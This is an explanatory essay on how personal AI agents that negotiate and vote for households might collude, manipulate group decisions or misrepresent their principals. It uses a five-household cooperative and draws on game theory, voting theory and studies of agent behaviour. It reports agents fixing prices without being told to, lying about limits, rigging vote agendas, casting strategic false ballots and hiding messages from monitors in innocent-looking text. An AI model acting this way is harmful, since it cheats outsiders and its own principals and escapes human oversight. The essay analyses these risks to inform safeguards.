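# Collusion and manipulation when personal AI agents negotiate for the members of a community

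## Personal agents in a shared community and the three risks

A personal agent is an AI system that negotiates, trades or votes for one person, its principal. Most personal agents today consist of a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) and software that lets the model work in a loop, in which it plans a step, takes it by sending a message or making an offer, observes the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop. Companies already offer agents that need little attention from their principals. Quasim (2026), in *Anthropic’s new AI agent Claude Duet can work while users are away*, reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had launched one.

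When several people in one building or workplace have personal agents, the agents start to negotiate with one another, and some of their agreements affect people who took no part in them.

### A cooperative of five households

Take a housing cooperative of five households, A to E. The cooperative and its prices are invented. A, B and C each own a parking bay; D and E have cars but no bay. The building hires contractors several times a year, and the households decide on repairs by majority vote, with one vote each. Every household has an agent.

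A household gives its agent some authority. For example, D's agent may rent a bay without asking but must check before it spends more than $500. The household also shares private information, and the most sensitive item is usually the reservation value, the worst terms the principal would still accept. D would pay up to $40 a month for B's bay on weekdays, and B would accept as little as $25. Finally, the agent gets a stake in the outcome, but only in the sense that it has an objective to pursue, since the household lives with the result.

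The supplier of the agent may have a stake too. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on AI agents in markets by Shahidi, Rusak and other economists, distinguishes "bring-your-own" agents, which a user carries from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A borrowed agent may work better on its home platform, but it may also steer deals in the platform's favor. If the company that manages the building lent all five households their agents, those agents might steer deals in the company's favor.

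Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how an exchange runs in practice. For one week, 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco bought and sold their belongings through Claude agents. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell, at what price and in what manner. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted listings in shared chat channels, made offers and counteroffers, and drew up and confirmed the deals. The employees did not approve deals before the agents closed them, and came in only at the end to swap the goods. Anthropic says it does not think agents should work this way in the real world.

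In the cooperative, D's agent would post a request for a weekday bay. B's agent might ask $45, D's might offer $28, and they might settle at $33. At any price *p* between $25 and $40, D gains 40 − *p* and B gains *p* − 25, for a total of $15 a month. The agents are haggling over how to split that $15, but neither knows the total because each knows only one end of the price range.

### The economic case for delegating

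Economists use the term "transaction costs" for the effort of using a market, which includes finding out prices, negotiating, writing a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs play a central part in how organisations take shape. Building on Coase, Shahidi and colleagues observe that AI agents could perform these tasks at very low cost. An agent can ask many roofers for quotes at once and negotiate for months, because it is limited by computing power rather than a person's free time.

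They expect the larger effect from deals that nobody would have attempted before. D needs a bay for a single Tuesday. The swap is worth perhaps $4 to D, too little to justify twenty minutes of messages to the neighbours and the embarrassment of asking, so today it doesn't happen. Agents could also narrow the gap in experience between a household, which buys a roof every few decades, and a roofer, who prices them every week. Agents could make better allocation procedures practical too. Some of the best methods for matching people with jobs or places need everyone to rank all the options, which few people will do, but an agent that knows the household's habits might supply the ranking. An agent could also ask an awkward question, such as whether the cooperative lets members pay for a repair in instalments, without revealing which household wants to know.

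I find no reason to doubt the direction of these effects, but their size is another matter.

Shahidi and colleagues reason mostly from theory and leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. They also describe one way the gains could cancel out, which is that when applying for a job takes no effort, employers get more applications than they can handle. Similarly, if five agents each ask thirty roofers for a quote on the same roof, the roofers get 150 requests in total and may stop answering.

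### Collusion

Collusion is coordination among agents that produces a gain at the expense of outsiders or the agents' own principals, and that goes against the rules or purpose of the setting. An outsider is anyone who is affected by an agreement but is not party to it, so D can be an outsider to a deal between A and B even if all three live on the same staircase.

Suppose the five agents pool their households' orders for new windows and ask several suppliers for a volume discount. They coordinate to push the price down, but a supplier who dislikes the terms can decline, and buying together is one of the purposes of a cooperative. Now suppose the agents of A, B and C agree that none of them will rent out a bay below $38. D and E then pay more because the three owners no longer compete. This is collusion, though the agents' messages might look much like the ones they sent to arrange the window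 order.

The bulk purchase can also be collusion. If a local handyman gets all his work from the building and the five agents agree on a ceiling for his hourly rate, they are acting as a buyers' cartel.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that collusion has no universal definition but generally means "secretive cooperation" at the expense of others. Secrecy is a poor test for agents, because they can keep prices high in full view. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, each aiming at its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. This is explicit collusion, which the parties arrange through messages. When they had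 no direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny using a public listings board. This is tacit collusion, which arises from watching what others do, and which economists explain with the theory of repeated games. Either kind is unprompted if no one instructed the agents to collude.

Hammond and colleagues add that it may be hard to attribute intent to simple systems, and that existing law may not cover what such systems do. A definition based on who loses and on the setting's purpose avoids both problems.

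### Governance manipulation

Governance manipulation means steering a group's decision by false reports, control of the agenda, vote trading, false identities or misleading persuasion. Control of the agenda is the least obvious item on that list, because it can work without a single false statement. Suppose the cooperative can afford one job this year, and the households rank the candidates like this:

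| Households | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | roof | lift | paint |
| C, D | lift | paint | roof |
| E | paint | roof | lift |

In a straight vote between two jobs, the roof beats the lift by three to two, the lift beats the paint by four to one, and the paint beats the roof by three to two. No option beats both of the others, so the order of voting decides the result. E's agent draws up the agenda, and it has worked out everyone's rankings from weeks of chat with the other agents. It schedules the vote between the roof and the lift first. The roof wins, then loses to the paint, so E gets its first choice even though four of the five households prefer the lift to the paint.

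Every vote in that example was sincere. The manipulation was that E's agent secretly used a task it held for all five households to serve one of them. The charge would be much weaker if the agent had published the order and its likely effect, and if any household could have demanded a different order. Open lobbying is permitted for the same reason. E's agent can write to all the others, say whom it acts for, and argue that damp walls get worse every winter, because the neighbours can check the claim and answer it. But if it falsely tells A that the roofer has no free dates and C that the lift has passed its inspection, it is misleading them rather than lobbying.

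Vote trading is the most debatable item. Two households that openly trade support, one for the lift and one for the roof, may simply be showing how much each cares. A secret trade that leaves the other three households with the bill is harder to defend. False identities are multiple accounts or agents that secretly belong to one party. They seem hard to use among residents who all know their neighbours, but easier for an outside contractor, who can submit three "competing" quotes. Shahidi and colleagues expect such attacks to become harder to detect as agents take over more online dealings.

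### Misrepresentation, for the principal or against them

Misrepresentation means giving a false picture of the principal's values or limits, whether for the principal's advantage or through the agent's own error or disloyalty. D's agent can bargain hard by opening at $28, refusing to explain itself and walking away twice, all without giving B's agent false information about D. But if it writes that D cannot pay more than $30, it has made a false statement. "This is my final offer" is a borderline case. Experienced bargainers discount the phrase, but a neighbour's agent may take it as a report of D's true limit. If that agent has good reason to do so, the phrase should count as a false statement.

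An agent that lies for D and an agent that fails D need different remedies. The lie about $30 may save D several dollars a month at B's expense. Lies told on a member's behalf can also leave the whole group worse off. Suppose the roof repair costs $10,000 and is worth $2,500 to each of the five households, and the cooperative divides the bill in proportion to the benefit each household reports. Every agent then has a reason to report less. If all five report $1,500, the total is $7,500, the repair appears to cost more than it is worth, and each household forgoes a net gain of $500.

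An agent can fail its principal without lying. If it mentions the $40 in its second message, it tells the truth but gives away most of D's gain. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between agents, warns of this leakage.

 

A test that scored only D's outcome would reward the lie about $30, and one that scored only truthfulness would pass the agent that gave the $40 away. Human agents owe their principals legal duties. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents in bargaining, cites a 2006 work by the American Law Institute that sets out those duties.

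Often the agent doesn't know enough about what its person wants. According to Shahidi and colleagues, this happens because people cannot state all their preferences and agents misread the ones they do state. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a trial in which agents traded books for employees, an agent's ranking of ten books after a five-minute chat agreed with its person's own ranking on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls the figure surprisingly good for so short a conversation, which is fair, but an honest agent could still easily choose the wrong book. Agents also make things up when it benefits nobody. In Anthropic's earlier office market, one agent excused a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place.

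### Where the risks sit among other multi-agent failures

Hammond and colleagues sort failures into three kinds by whether cooperation is desirable and how far the agents' objectives overlap. Miscoordination is failure when cooperation is desirable and the objectives are identical. To demonstrate it, they fine-tuned one model on the American rule of pulling right for an ambulance and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. Conflict is failure when cooperation is desirable but the objectives only partly overlap, and it covers any outcome that could be better for one party without being worse for another. Collusion is cooperation where it is undesirable.

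This scheme has no separate category for misrepresentation. Hammond and colleagues treat private information, and the deception it invites, as one of seven risk factors that can lead to the failures. In the parking deal, misrepresentation leads to conflict when D's agent claims a limit of $30 and B's agent claims a minimum of $35, so a trade worth $15 a month to the two households falls through. Governance manipulation falls partly under deception, partly under security, and also under collusion when several agents take part. The scheme leaves out risks that would arise in much the same way with a single AI system, so it largely excludes cases where an agent merely misunderstands its own principal.

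*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) groups the risks differently, into strategic manipulation, failures of collective judgement and failures of governance. The second category includes cases where agents drift towards the majority or defer to a designated leader when the evidence is mixed. The cooperative could therefore make a bad decision by vote even if nobody rigged it.

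The practical guidance does not quite cover the cooperative. Reid and colleagues describe three tiers: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. Five households with a common rulebook come closest to the middle tier, but Reid and colleagues assume that an organisation governs at least one agent, and they do not directly analyse dealings between consumers' agents.

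### What changes when the representative is software

Landlords, brokers and committee members colluded, rigged agendas and lied long before AI. One difference with personal agents is that sending a message takes less effort. Lobbying four neighbours separately, with a different argument for each, used to take a person an evening, but an agent can do it before every vote.

Many agents may also run on one model. Human representatives differ in temper and habit, which makes it harder for them to all act the same way. Anthropic found that in one run, 18 of 30 agents building a game independently picked the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated game where each player gains by betraying the others, its agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed at the same moment. The company expects more variety in real-world use, where agents have different backgrounds and come from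 different developers. There would be less variety among five households that all took the agent their building manager offered.

Speed matters because the usual checks depend on people, who act more slowly than agents. By the time C reads about a price floor on parking, the agents may have renewed it for a year. Reputation restrains people who expect to meet again, but it has less effect on agents, which Anthropic describes as entering the market with "no reputation to lose". Households do have reputations to protect, and some will instruct their agents with that in mind. A participant in the office market asked his agent to be nice and not haggle because the other side would be his coworkers.

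Agents' dealings can leave a fuller written record than a conversation between neighbours, but the record only helps if somebody reads it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* warns that stronger coordination between agents could make their agreements harder for people to oversee or interrupt. People who read the record may also miss hidden messages. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and others in which GPT-4 passed messages to another model inside innocent-looking text, without detection 26% of the time. The experimenters had told GPT-4 to do this, so the figure measures the ability of a model that is now old. It doesn't show whether a household's agent would hide messages unasked.

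## What economic theory says about collusion among agents

When agents agree on a price floor for parking, each seller would earn more for a while by charging less. Whether the agreement lasts depends mainly on how much the sellers care about future income.

### When a price agreement lasts

In a slightly different version of the cooperative, C has bought a second car, so only A and B have parking to rent out, and C, D and E all rent from them. A and B each earn $4 a week when their agents compete and $10 when both agents keep the price high. If A's agent charges a little less than B's, A takes most of the business and earns $16 that week, while B earns nothing. B's agent then cuts its price too, and both households earn $4 a week from then on.

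If there were only one week, A's agent should set the low price. It would earn $16 instead of $10 if B's agent priced high, and $4 instead of nothing if B's agent priced low. The same is true for B's agent, so each earns $4 when both could have earned $10 by pricing high. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Later weeks change the sum, because undercutting brings an extra $6 now and costs $6 in every week that follows. Let δ be the weight that a seller puts on next week's income, so that a dollar next week counts as δ dollars today and a dollar in two weeks as δ². Holding the price is then worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 16 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Holding the price is at least as good when

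δ ≥ (16 − 10)/(16 − 4) = 0.5.

If four households share the same totals, each earns $5 under the agreement and $2 under competition, while an undercutter still takes $16. The threshold rises to (16 − 5)/(16 − 2) = 11/14, or about 0.79, because a seller with a smaller share has more to gain by cheating and less to lose afterwards.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, derive the threshold for the textbook case, in which competition wipes out all profit and a cheater captures the whole market. It is 1 − 1/*n* for *n* sellers, so 0.5 for two and 0.75 for four. They add that sellers must want to carry out the retaliation. In the parking market they do, because B's agent only loses money by keeping its price up after A has cut.

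These thresholds are low for real people. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a week's delay reduces the value of a dollar by about 0.1%. The chance that the dealings end before next week, for instance because B sells the flat, matters far more, but even a 20% chance of that every week leaves a weight of about 0.8, which is just enough for four sellers. Collusion is therefore possible in theory in almost any market that meets weekly. Competition is possible too, because an agent that expects its rival to charge the low price can do no better than match it. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory identifies the possible equilibria (outcomes from which no single party gains by departing) but does not predict which one will emerge.

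### What helps collusion, and whether AI agents change it

The same arithmetic gives a threshold for other versions of the parking deal. The higher the threshold, the more fragile the agreement.

| Version of the parking deal | Lowest δ at which the agreement lasts |
|---|---|
| Two sellers who set prices every week | 0.50 |
| Three sellers with the same totals | 0.70 |
| Four sellers with the same totals | 0.79 |
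| Two sellers who set prices every four weeks | 0.84 |
| Two sellers, with a one-in-four chance each week that one notices the other's undercutting | 0.80 |
| Two sellers, with a one-in-five chance each week that the renters discover the agreement and end it for good | 0.63 |

**Number of agents.** Delegation could add sellers, since a household that would never bother to advertise a bay may let its agent do so. It also makes outside competitors easier to find, because D's agent can check every garage in the district before it pays the neighbours' price. Both effects hinder collusion. In the textbook model, a one-in-two chance each period that a newcomer undercuts everyone raises the two-seller threshold from 0.5 to 0.67. But four sellers whose agents run on one model may price more like a single seller than four rivals.

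**Messages.** Talk helps sellers settle on one of many possible prices and agree on what counts as cheating. It doesn't move the threshold in the example, because it leaves the incomes unchanged. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a Christmas promotion would break a tacit understanding, and sellers who cannot talk have no good way to find out. Talk may also hold larger groups together. The economists Davies and Olczak note that prosecuted cartels have six members on average, in stark contrast with the findings of experiments on tacit collusion, though prosecutors may catch big cartels more often. Agents can settle questions like the one about the promotion with almost no effort, and communication is probably the condition they change most.

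**Repetition.** Frequent dealings make collusion easier to sustain because retaliation comes sooner. A cheater gets an hour of extra profit if a rival agent can reprice every hour, but a year if a rival landlord reviews the rent every January. Buyers can make collusion harder by buying more at once and less often. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the American government's bulk purchases of vaccines, which gave bidders more reason to undercut because each auction was worth more and the next was further off. D and E could ask for one-year leases for the same reason.

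A known end date is worse for colluders than a long interval. If A and B both know that the garage closes on 31 December, neither can punish the other after the last week, so both will undercut in that week. That leaves no agreement to protect in the week before, so they will undercut then too, and the same reasoning, which economists call backward induction, applies to every earlier week. Replacing an agent with a newer model does not necessarily create such an end, because the new agent can read the old one's messages and continue the collusion.

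**Visible prices.** A seller who sees only its own sales cannot tell whether a week without sales means that a partner undercut the agreed price or that demand was low. In the model Ivaldi and colleagues use here, sellers respond to any such week with a temporary price war, long enough to make undercutting unprofitable. If there is no demand more than half the time, no price war is long enough. AI agents can monitor every public listing continuously, so a listings board that helps renters compare prices also helps sellers detect undercutting. But agents can also quote each renter a private price, which makes undercutting harder to detect. Which effect is larger depends on how the market is designed.

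**Side payments.** Collusion is harder to sustain when partners share the profit unequally. In the textbook model, a seller who gets a share *s* of the joint profit keeps to the agreement only if δ, the weight it puts on future profit, is at least 1 − *s*. A partner with a quarter of the profit therefore needs a δ of at least 0.75, but a side payment that raises its share to a half lowers the threshold to 0.5. Agents with authority to spend can make such payments in seconds, and they can also offer favours, such as support in the next vote on repairs. A household can partly prevent this by limiting what its agent may give away.

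**Detection by outsiders.** Discovery does little to deter collusion if the only consequence is a return to competition. As the last row of the table shows, the renters would need a better than even chance of catching the agreement each week to remove A and B's reason to try it. Adding a penalty makes discovery a much stronger deterrent. Agents leave written records that make checking easier, but tacit collusion involves no agreement to find in them.

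### Collusion against the agents' own principals

In the parking market, the agents serve their households and harm the renters. Agents can also collude against the people they work for. Tirole modeled this in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published 1986).

An owner hires a worker to make parts and a supervisor to inspect them. The owner sees only that the parts arrive. The supervisor takes a sample, counts the faulty parts and reports the number. As long as the owner can see every payment among the three, it is easy to get honest reports and careful work. The owner pays the supervisor a flat wage, so the supervisor has no reason to lie. The owner pays the worker less when the report is bad, so the worker has a reason to take care.

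If the worker and the supervisor can make a side deal that the owner cannot see, the supervisor will report no faults whatever the sample contains, because that report raises the worker's pay and the two can split the increase. The owner then gets nothing for the supervisor's wage, and in this extreme case would do better to hire no supervisor. The problem is less severe if the owner eventually sees some independent sign of quality, such as customers' complaints, and can tie the supervisor's pay to it.

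Tirole expects most hidden payments to be something other than money. As evidence that such coalitions exist and distort information, he cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a French state office and the state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their employees when managers wanted information. Long relationships make these coalitions easier to enforce, which is Tirole's explanation for why organisations bring in outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. He also argues that the risk of coalitions pushes organisations towards impersonal rules, which leave supervisors less discretion. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model to a supervisor whom the worker pays in advance to stop monitoring.

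A household that has one AI agent negotiate repairs and a second one check the contracts has set up a hierarchy of this kind. The model applies only if the two agents have something to trade. A checker that gains nothing from a favourable report cannot be bribed. If the two agents also review each other's work on other jobs, they can trade leniency. If one company supplies both agents and earns a fee on every contract, it gains when the checker passes everything. A checker might also be lenient because it runs on the same AI model as the negotiator and misses the same mistakes. That would hurt the household just as much, but it isn't collusion, and blocking side payments wouldn't fix it.

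### Agents that can read each other's programs

Collusion in the parking market depends on the agents expecting to deal with each other again in later weeks. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that programs can sustain the same agreement in a single encounter if they can read one another's code.

In his set-up, each player submits a program to a computer, and each program can compare its own text with the other's before it chooses an action. In the parking market, the program would hold the price if the other program is identical to it and undercut otherwise. When A and B both submit this program, each earns $10. If A submits anything else, B's program undercuts and A earns at most $4. Neither household gains by switching, even though there is only one week, so nobody can retaliate later.

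Tennenholtz proved the same for any number of players. The program contains one punishment for each player who might depart from it. It can support any achievable outcome that gives every player at least the payoff it could secure if all the others tried to minimize that payoff. In the parking market, that minimum payoff is $4. A similar result holds for patient players in repeated games, but this one does not require patience.

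An agreement that requires programs to be exact copies would fail if one program's text had a single extra space. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that look for proofs about each other's behaviour instead. One of these programs defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit it, because a valid proof guarantees the opponent's cooperation.

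Two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each needs a proof about the other first. This follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, which says that if a system can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof, the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. A proof of it would lead both programs to cooperate, which would make it true, so by the theorem it has a proof. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) covers another approach, in which each program usually simulates the other but has a small probability of cooperating without doing so, so the chain of simulations eventually stops.

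In practice, agents will usually have only partial information about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with eight simple programs playing a prisoner's dilemma, where programs that earn more become more common over time. It measures transparency as the share of uncertainty about an opponent's identity that the available information removes. When a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% confident of facing a suitable partner, every population ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed a transparency of at most 0.14 to reach full cooperation.

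The exact figures for the jump apply only to this set of programs and partly depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, though without a single clean threshold. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy programs differ greatly from language models.

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules, so nobody can yet prove how a household's agent will behave. Even ordinary code has been hard to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament of programs that could read one another, in which analysis of the opponent's code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. Language models may make such analysis possible again by writing short programs to play for them. In the experiments of *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source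 Games* (2025), models submitted strategies in Python and developed ways to parse the other side's code. A and B would not even need code if each could verify the other agent's standing instructions. Such verification would also let two neighbours who do not trust each other commit to a fair swap, so a ban on it would make such swaps harder.

### Why a good bargain can harm outsiders

Economists call a bargain efficient for its parties when no other agreement would make one of them better off without making another worse off. This test ignores the effects on everyone else. The price agreement between A and B passes it if $10 each is the most they can jointly earn. Together they earn $12 a week more than they would under competition. C, D and E lose at least that much, and they lose more if the high price stops someone from renting who would have paid more than the bay costs to provide.

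A deal can also cause a net loss without any collusion. Suppose A rents a bay to a courier firm whose vans arrive at five in the morning. A and the firm together gain $12 a week, but the noise costs C, D and E $5 each, for a net loss of $3. If the three neighbours bargained as one, they could offer A and the firm $13 a week to drop the plan, and everybody would be better off than under the deal. But no neighbour would pay $13 alone to avoid a $5 loss, and each would prefer that the other two pay.

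Easier negotiation helps if it includes the neighbours, and agents could organise their joint offer in minutes. This is the hopeful reading of Coase. But easier negotiation does harm if the agents of A and the firm only get better at finding deals that leave others worse off. The outcome depends on who learns of a deal before it closes and who has a right to object, and skilled bargaining by agents doesn't by itself give anyone earlier notice or a stronger right to object.

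### Whether language models fit the assumptions

All of these economic models assume players with stable aims, usually profit, who compare the consequences of their actions. A language model may have no such aims. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested what models choose when their instructions leave an economic trade-off open, and found that their choices depend on how the options are presented. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a wider set of tests. The results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, and they do not show that a model has a stable utility function (a consistent ranking of outcomes). If A's agent ranks outcomes differently from one day to the next, a threshold of 0.5 is a poor guide to what it will do.

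This is a serious objection to using the thresholds as forecasts, but it is weaker when a household supplies the aim. An agent told to "earn as much as you can from the bay" does not need its own preference for money, and the instability in those tests concerns choices that the instructions left open. Whether the agent would keep following the instruction over many weeks still needs testing.

The most direct test would vary δ, the weight agents place on the future, while holding everything else fixed. If agents charge high prices when δ is high and low prices when it is low, with the change near the calculated threshold, the theory helps explain their behavior. If they charge high prices even when δ is 0.1, something else explains it, perhaps a habit of agreeableness from training. Experimenters should also force one agent to cut its price and watch whether the others retaliate, because high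 prices alone don't show that the agents are enforcing an agreement. They would then repeat the experiment with new wording and newer models.

Existing experiments cover parts of this, mostly with cooperation games rather than pricing. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents decided whether to give up something to benefit another agent when future payoffs were weighted at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99. Most models cooperated more as the weight rose, especially those built for step-by-step reasoning. However, the agents used the stated weight in their written reasoning, so they may have been applying a textbook rule that they would not apply when negotiating over a parking bay.

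*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different developers behaved differently in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. As the chance that each round would be the last rose from 10% to 25%, Google's Gemini models became less willing to forgive a betrayal, and at 75% they always defected, as theory predicts. OpenAI's models became more forgiving over the same 10% to 25% range. These models are now old, but the difference shows why a result from one developer's agents can't be assumed to hold for all agents.

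A high rate of cooperation doesn't on its own show whether agents cooperate because they expect a long future or out of habit. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs give the same threshold as the two-seller parking market, 0.5. They cooperated between 89% and 95% of the time, right through to the last round. Backward induction would predict defection from the start if players knew when the game would end, but nobody had told the models. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses a better design for distinguishing the two explanations, borrowed from experiments with people, in which some games have a known last round and others continue with a stated probability.

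Collusion may also arise where no agent has a profit to pursue. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared task and opened a secret channel between two of them, without telling them to collude. Across nineteen models, they report unprompted collusion in both messages and actions, with most models showing some tendency towards it. One of their example messages is mild, though. In it, an agent claims a job that suits it and suggests that its partner avoid duplicating the work. In other runs, agents planned in their messages to collude but often did not carry out the plan, so counting only the messages would overstate the harm to outsiders.

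## What voting theory and bargaining theory say about misreported preferences

An agent acting alone can also benefit its household by misreporting what the household wants. Whether this helps depends on the rule that turns the households' reports into a decision. Theorists have identified the rules under which a false report never helps, and there are few of them when the choice is among three or more options.

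### Why most votes can reward a false ballot

The cooperative is again choosing between the roof, the lift and the paint. A and B rank them roof, lift, paint. C and D rank them lift, paint, roof, and E ranks them paint, roof, lift. This time the cooperative votes only once, using the Borda count, which gives a job two points for each first place and one for each second place. If everyone votes honestly, the lift wins with 6 points, ahead of the roof with 5 and the paint with 4.

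Now suppose A's agent knows how the others will vote. It falsely ranks the lift last instead of second, which leaves all three jobs with 5 points. The cooperative settles ties in favour of the oldest request, the roof, so A gets its first choice. But if B's agent also ranks its second choice last, the paint wins with 6 points, and A and B get the job they both like least.

A different points system would not solve the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, take as their starting point, covers every rule that picks one winner from three or more options without using chance and lets voters hold any ranking. Such a rule must have at least one of these properties:

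- One fixed voter always gets their first choice.
- Some option can never win, whatever the ballots.
- In some situation, a voter can get a better result with a false ballot.

A cooperative would reject the first two, so it has to accept the third. Under the theorem, lying can help a voter in some votes but not necessarily in all. If all five households put the roof first, for example, none of them can gain by lying.

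Replacing the ballot with a discussion among the agents would not help either. Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that, apart from trivial procedures, no procedure without chance can guarantee every participant a strategy that is best regardless of what the others do. This holds whatever moves the procedure allows, so it applies to agents that settle the repair in a chat channel under fixed rules as well as to agents that fill in ballots.

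Voting theorists call any insincere ballot "manipulation", and some see little harm in it. Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons to care. One that is especially relevant to personal agents is that voters who know less cast less effective votes. If A pays for an agent that searches for lies that help A, and E uses a free one that only reports E's true ranking, A has more influence than E even though the rule gives them equal votes.

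The theorem doesn't apply to every choice. In a majority vote between two options, a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. Lying also doesn't help when the options lie along a line and the group picks the middle proposal, as long as each household has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they lie from it in either direction. Suppose five households want to pay $20, $30, $50, $60 and $90 a month into the repair fund, and the cooperative adopts the middle figure, $50. The household that wants $90 gains nothing by asking for $200, because the middle figure stays at $50. It could change the result only by asking for less than $50, which would lower it. The three repair jobs don't lie along such a line, and the cooperative can't arrange them along one.

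Choosing partly at random can also remove the incentive to lie, but only a few kinds of rule do so. The cooperative could draw one household at random and adopt its first choice, or draw two jobs at random and hold a majority vote between them. Gibbard showed in 1977 that every random rule under which a voter never gains by lying is a mixture of rules that each either depend on at most one voter or let at most two options win.

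### Whether a profitable lie is hard to find

A's agent had to find the right false ballot. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that a voting rule might be safe in practice if that search took too long, but they also showed that for many rules it doesn't. Their method, which the *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) set out for the Borda count among others, puts the desired winner first and then fills each lower place with any option that can go there without beating the desired winner. A's agent therefore puts the roof first. Putting the lift second would make it win by 6 points to 5, so the agent puts the paint second, which produces the tie that the roof wins, and the lift last.

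Some voting rules make a profitable lie hard to compute. Under the single transferable vote, the option with the fewest first places drops out, its ballots pass to their next choice, and the process repeats until one option remains. Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that finding a profitable lie under this rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Collusion can make the search harder. Under the Borda count, one liar's best ballot is easy to compute, but coordinating the ballots of two liars is NP-hard.

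These results give the cooperative almost no protection, because they depend on the number of options growing without limit. Three jobs can be ranked in only six ways, so two colluding agents have 36 pairs of ballots to try. Even with many options, the hard cases seem to be rare. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) simulated millions of elections, and in almost every one a program could easily find a successful lie or prove that none existed. The number of steps in one known method grows by a factor of about 1.62 with each extra option. For 20 options, that is roughly 15,000 steps per voter, compared with more than two quintillion possible rankings.

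*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that, under any reasonable rule for choosing among three options, a random voter who casts a random false ballot has a non-negligible chance of getting a result they prefer. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) reviews this research and concludes that the computational difficulty of manipulating a vote is an ineffective barrier in many settings.

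The hope had faded before anyone had a personal agent, but agents change who can search for the best ballot. Few households would have written a program to optimise a ballot about a lift, but an agent can write one in seconds.

Lack of information about other ballots is a better barrier to manipulation than the difficulty of computing a successful lie. Nearly all of these results assume that the liar knows every other ballot, which Conitzer and Walsh call a strong assumption. A's lie works only because A's agent knows that the totals are 6, 5 and 4, and it backfires if B's agent has the same plan. Agents that talk for weeks before a vote can weaken this protection by revealing their households' rankings. Sealed, simultaneous ballots would help, and so would instructing agents not to discuss rankings.

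### Agenda control and vote trading

Earlier, E's agent got the paint chosen by scheduling a vote between the roof and the lift, then a vote between the winner and the paint. That schedule is a voting rule, so the theorem applies to it too. A's agent can foresee that the roof would lose to the paint in the second vote. If it votes for the lift in the first round, against A's ranking, the lift beats the roof by three to two and then beats the paint by four to one. A gets its second choice instead of its third, and E gets its last choice.

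Whoever sets the agenda still has power when the households look ahead. If E's agent expects the others to vote this way, it can schedule the lift against the paint first and the winner against the roof. C and D see that the lift would lose to the roof, so they vote for the paint, which wins both rounds. With these rankings, each of the three options wins under some order, whether the households all vote sincerely or all look ahead.

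The cooperative could draw the order by lot after the agents have submitted full rankings. E's agent then couldn't control the order, and A's agent couldn't predict which lie would help. Conitzer and Walsh describe a related idea, a preliminary round of paired contests, which often makes profitable lies harder to compute. How much harder depends on when the organisers announce the pairings. The drawback of the lottery is that each job wins a third of the time if everyone is honest, so the result depends partly on luck.

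Vote trading can pass projects that would fail if each were voted on separately. Suppose a community has five households, A to E, and A, B and C each want a different project. Each project is worth $7 after costs to the household that wants it and costs each of the other four $3, so it lowers the group's total by $5 and would fail by four votes to one. If the agents for A, B and C agree to vote for all three projects, each passes by three to two. A, B and C then gain $1 each, and D and E lose $9 each.

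If each project were worth $13 to its household instead of $7, the same trade would raise the group's total by $3, though D and E would still lose $9 each. Whether a trade helps the group depends on how much each household values the projects, which a majority vote doesn't measure.

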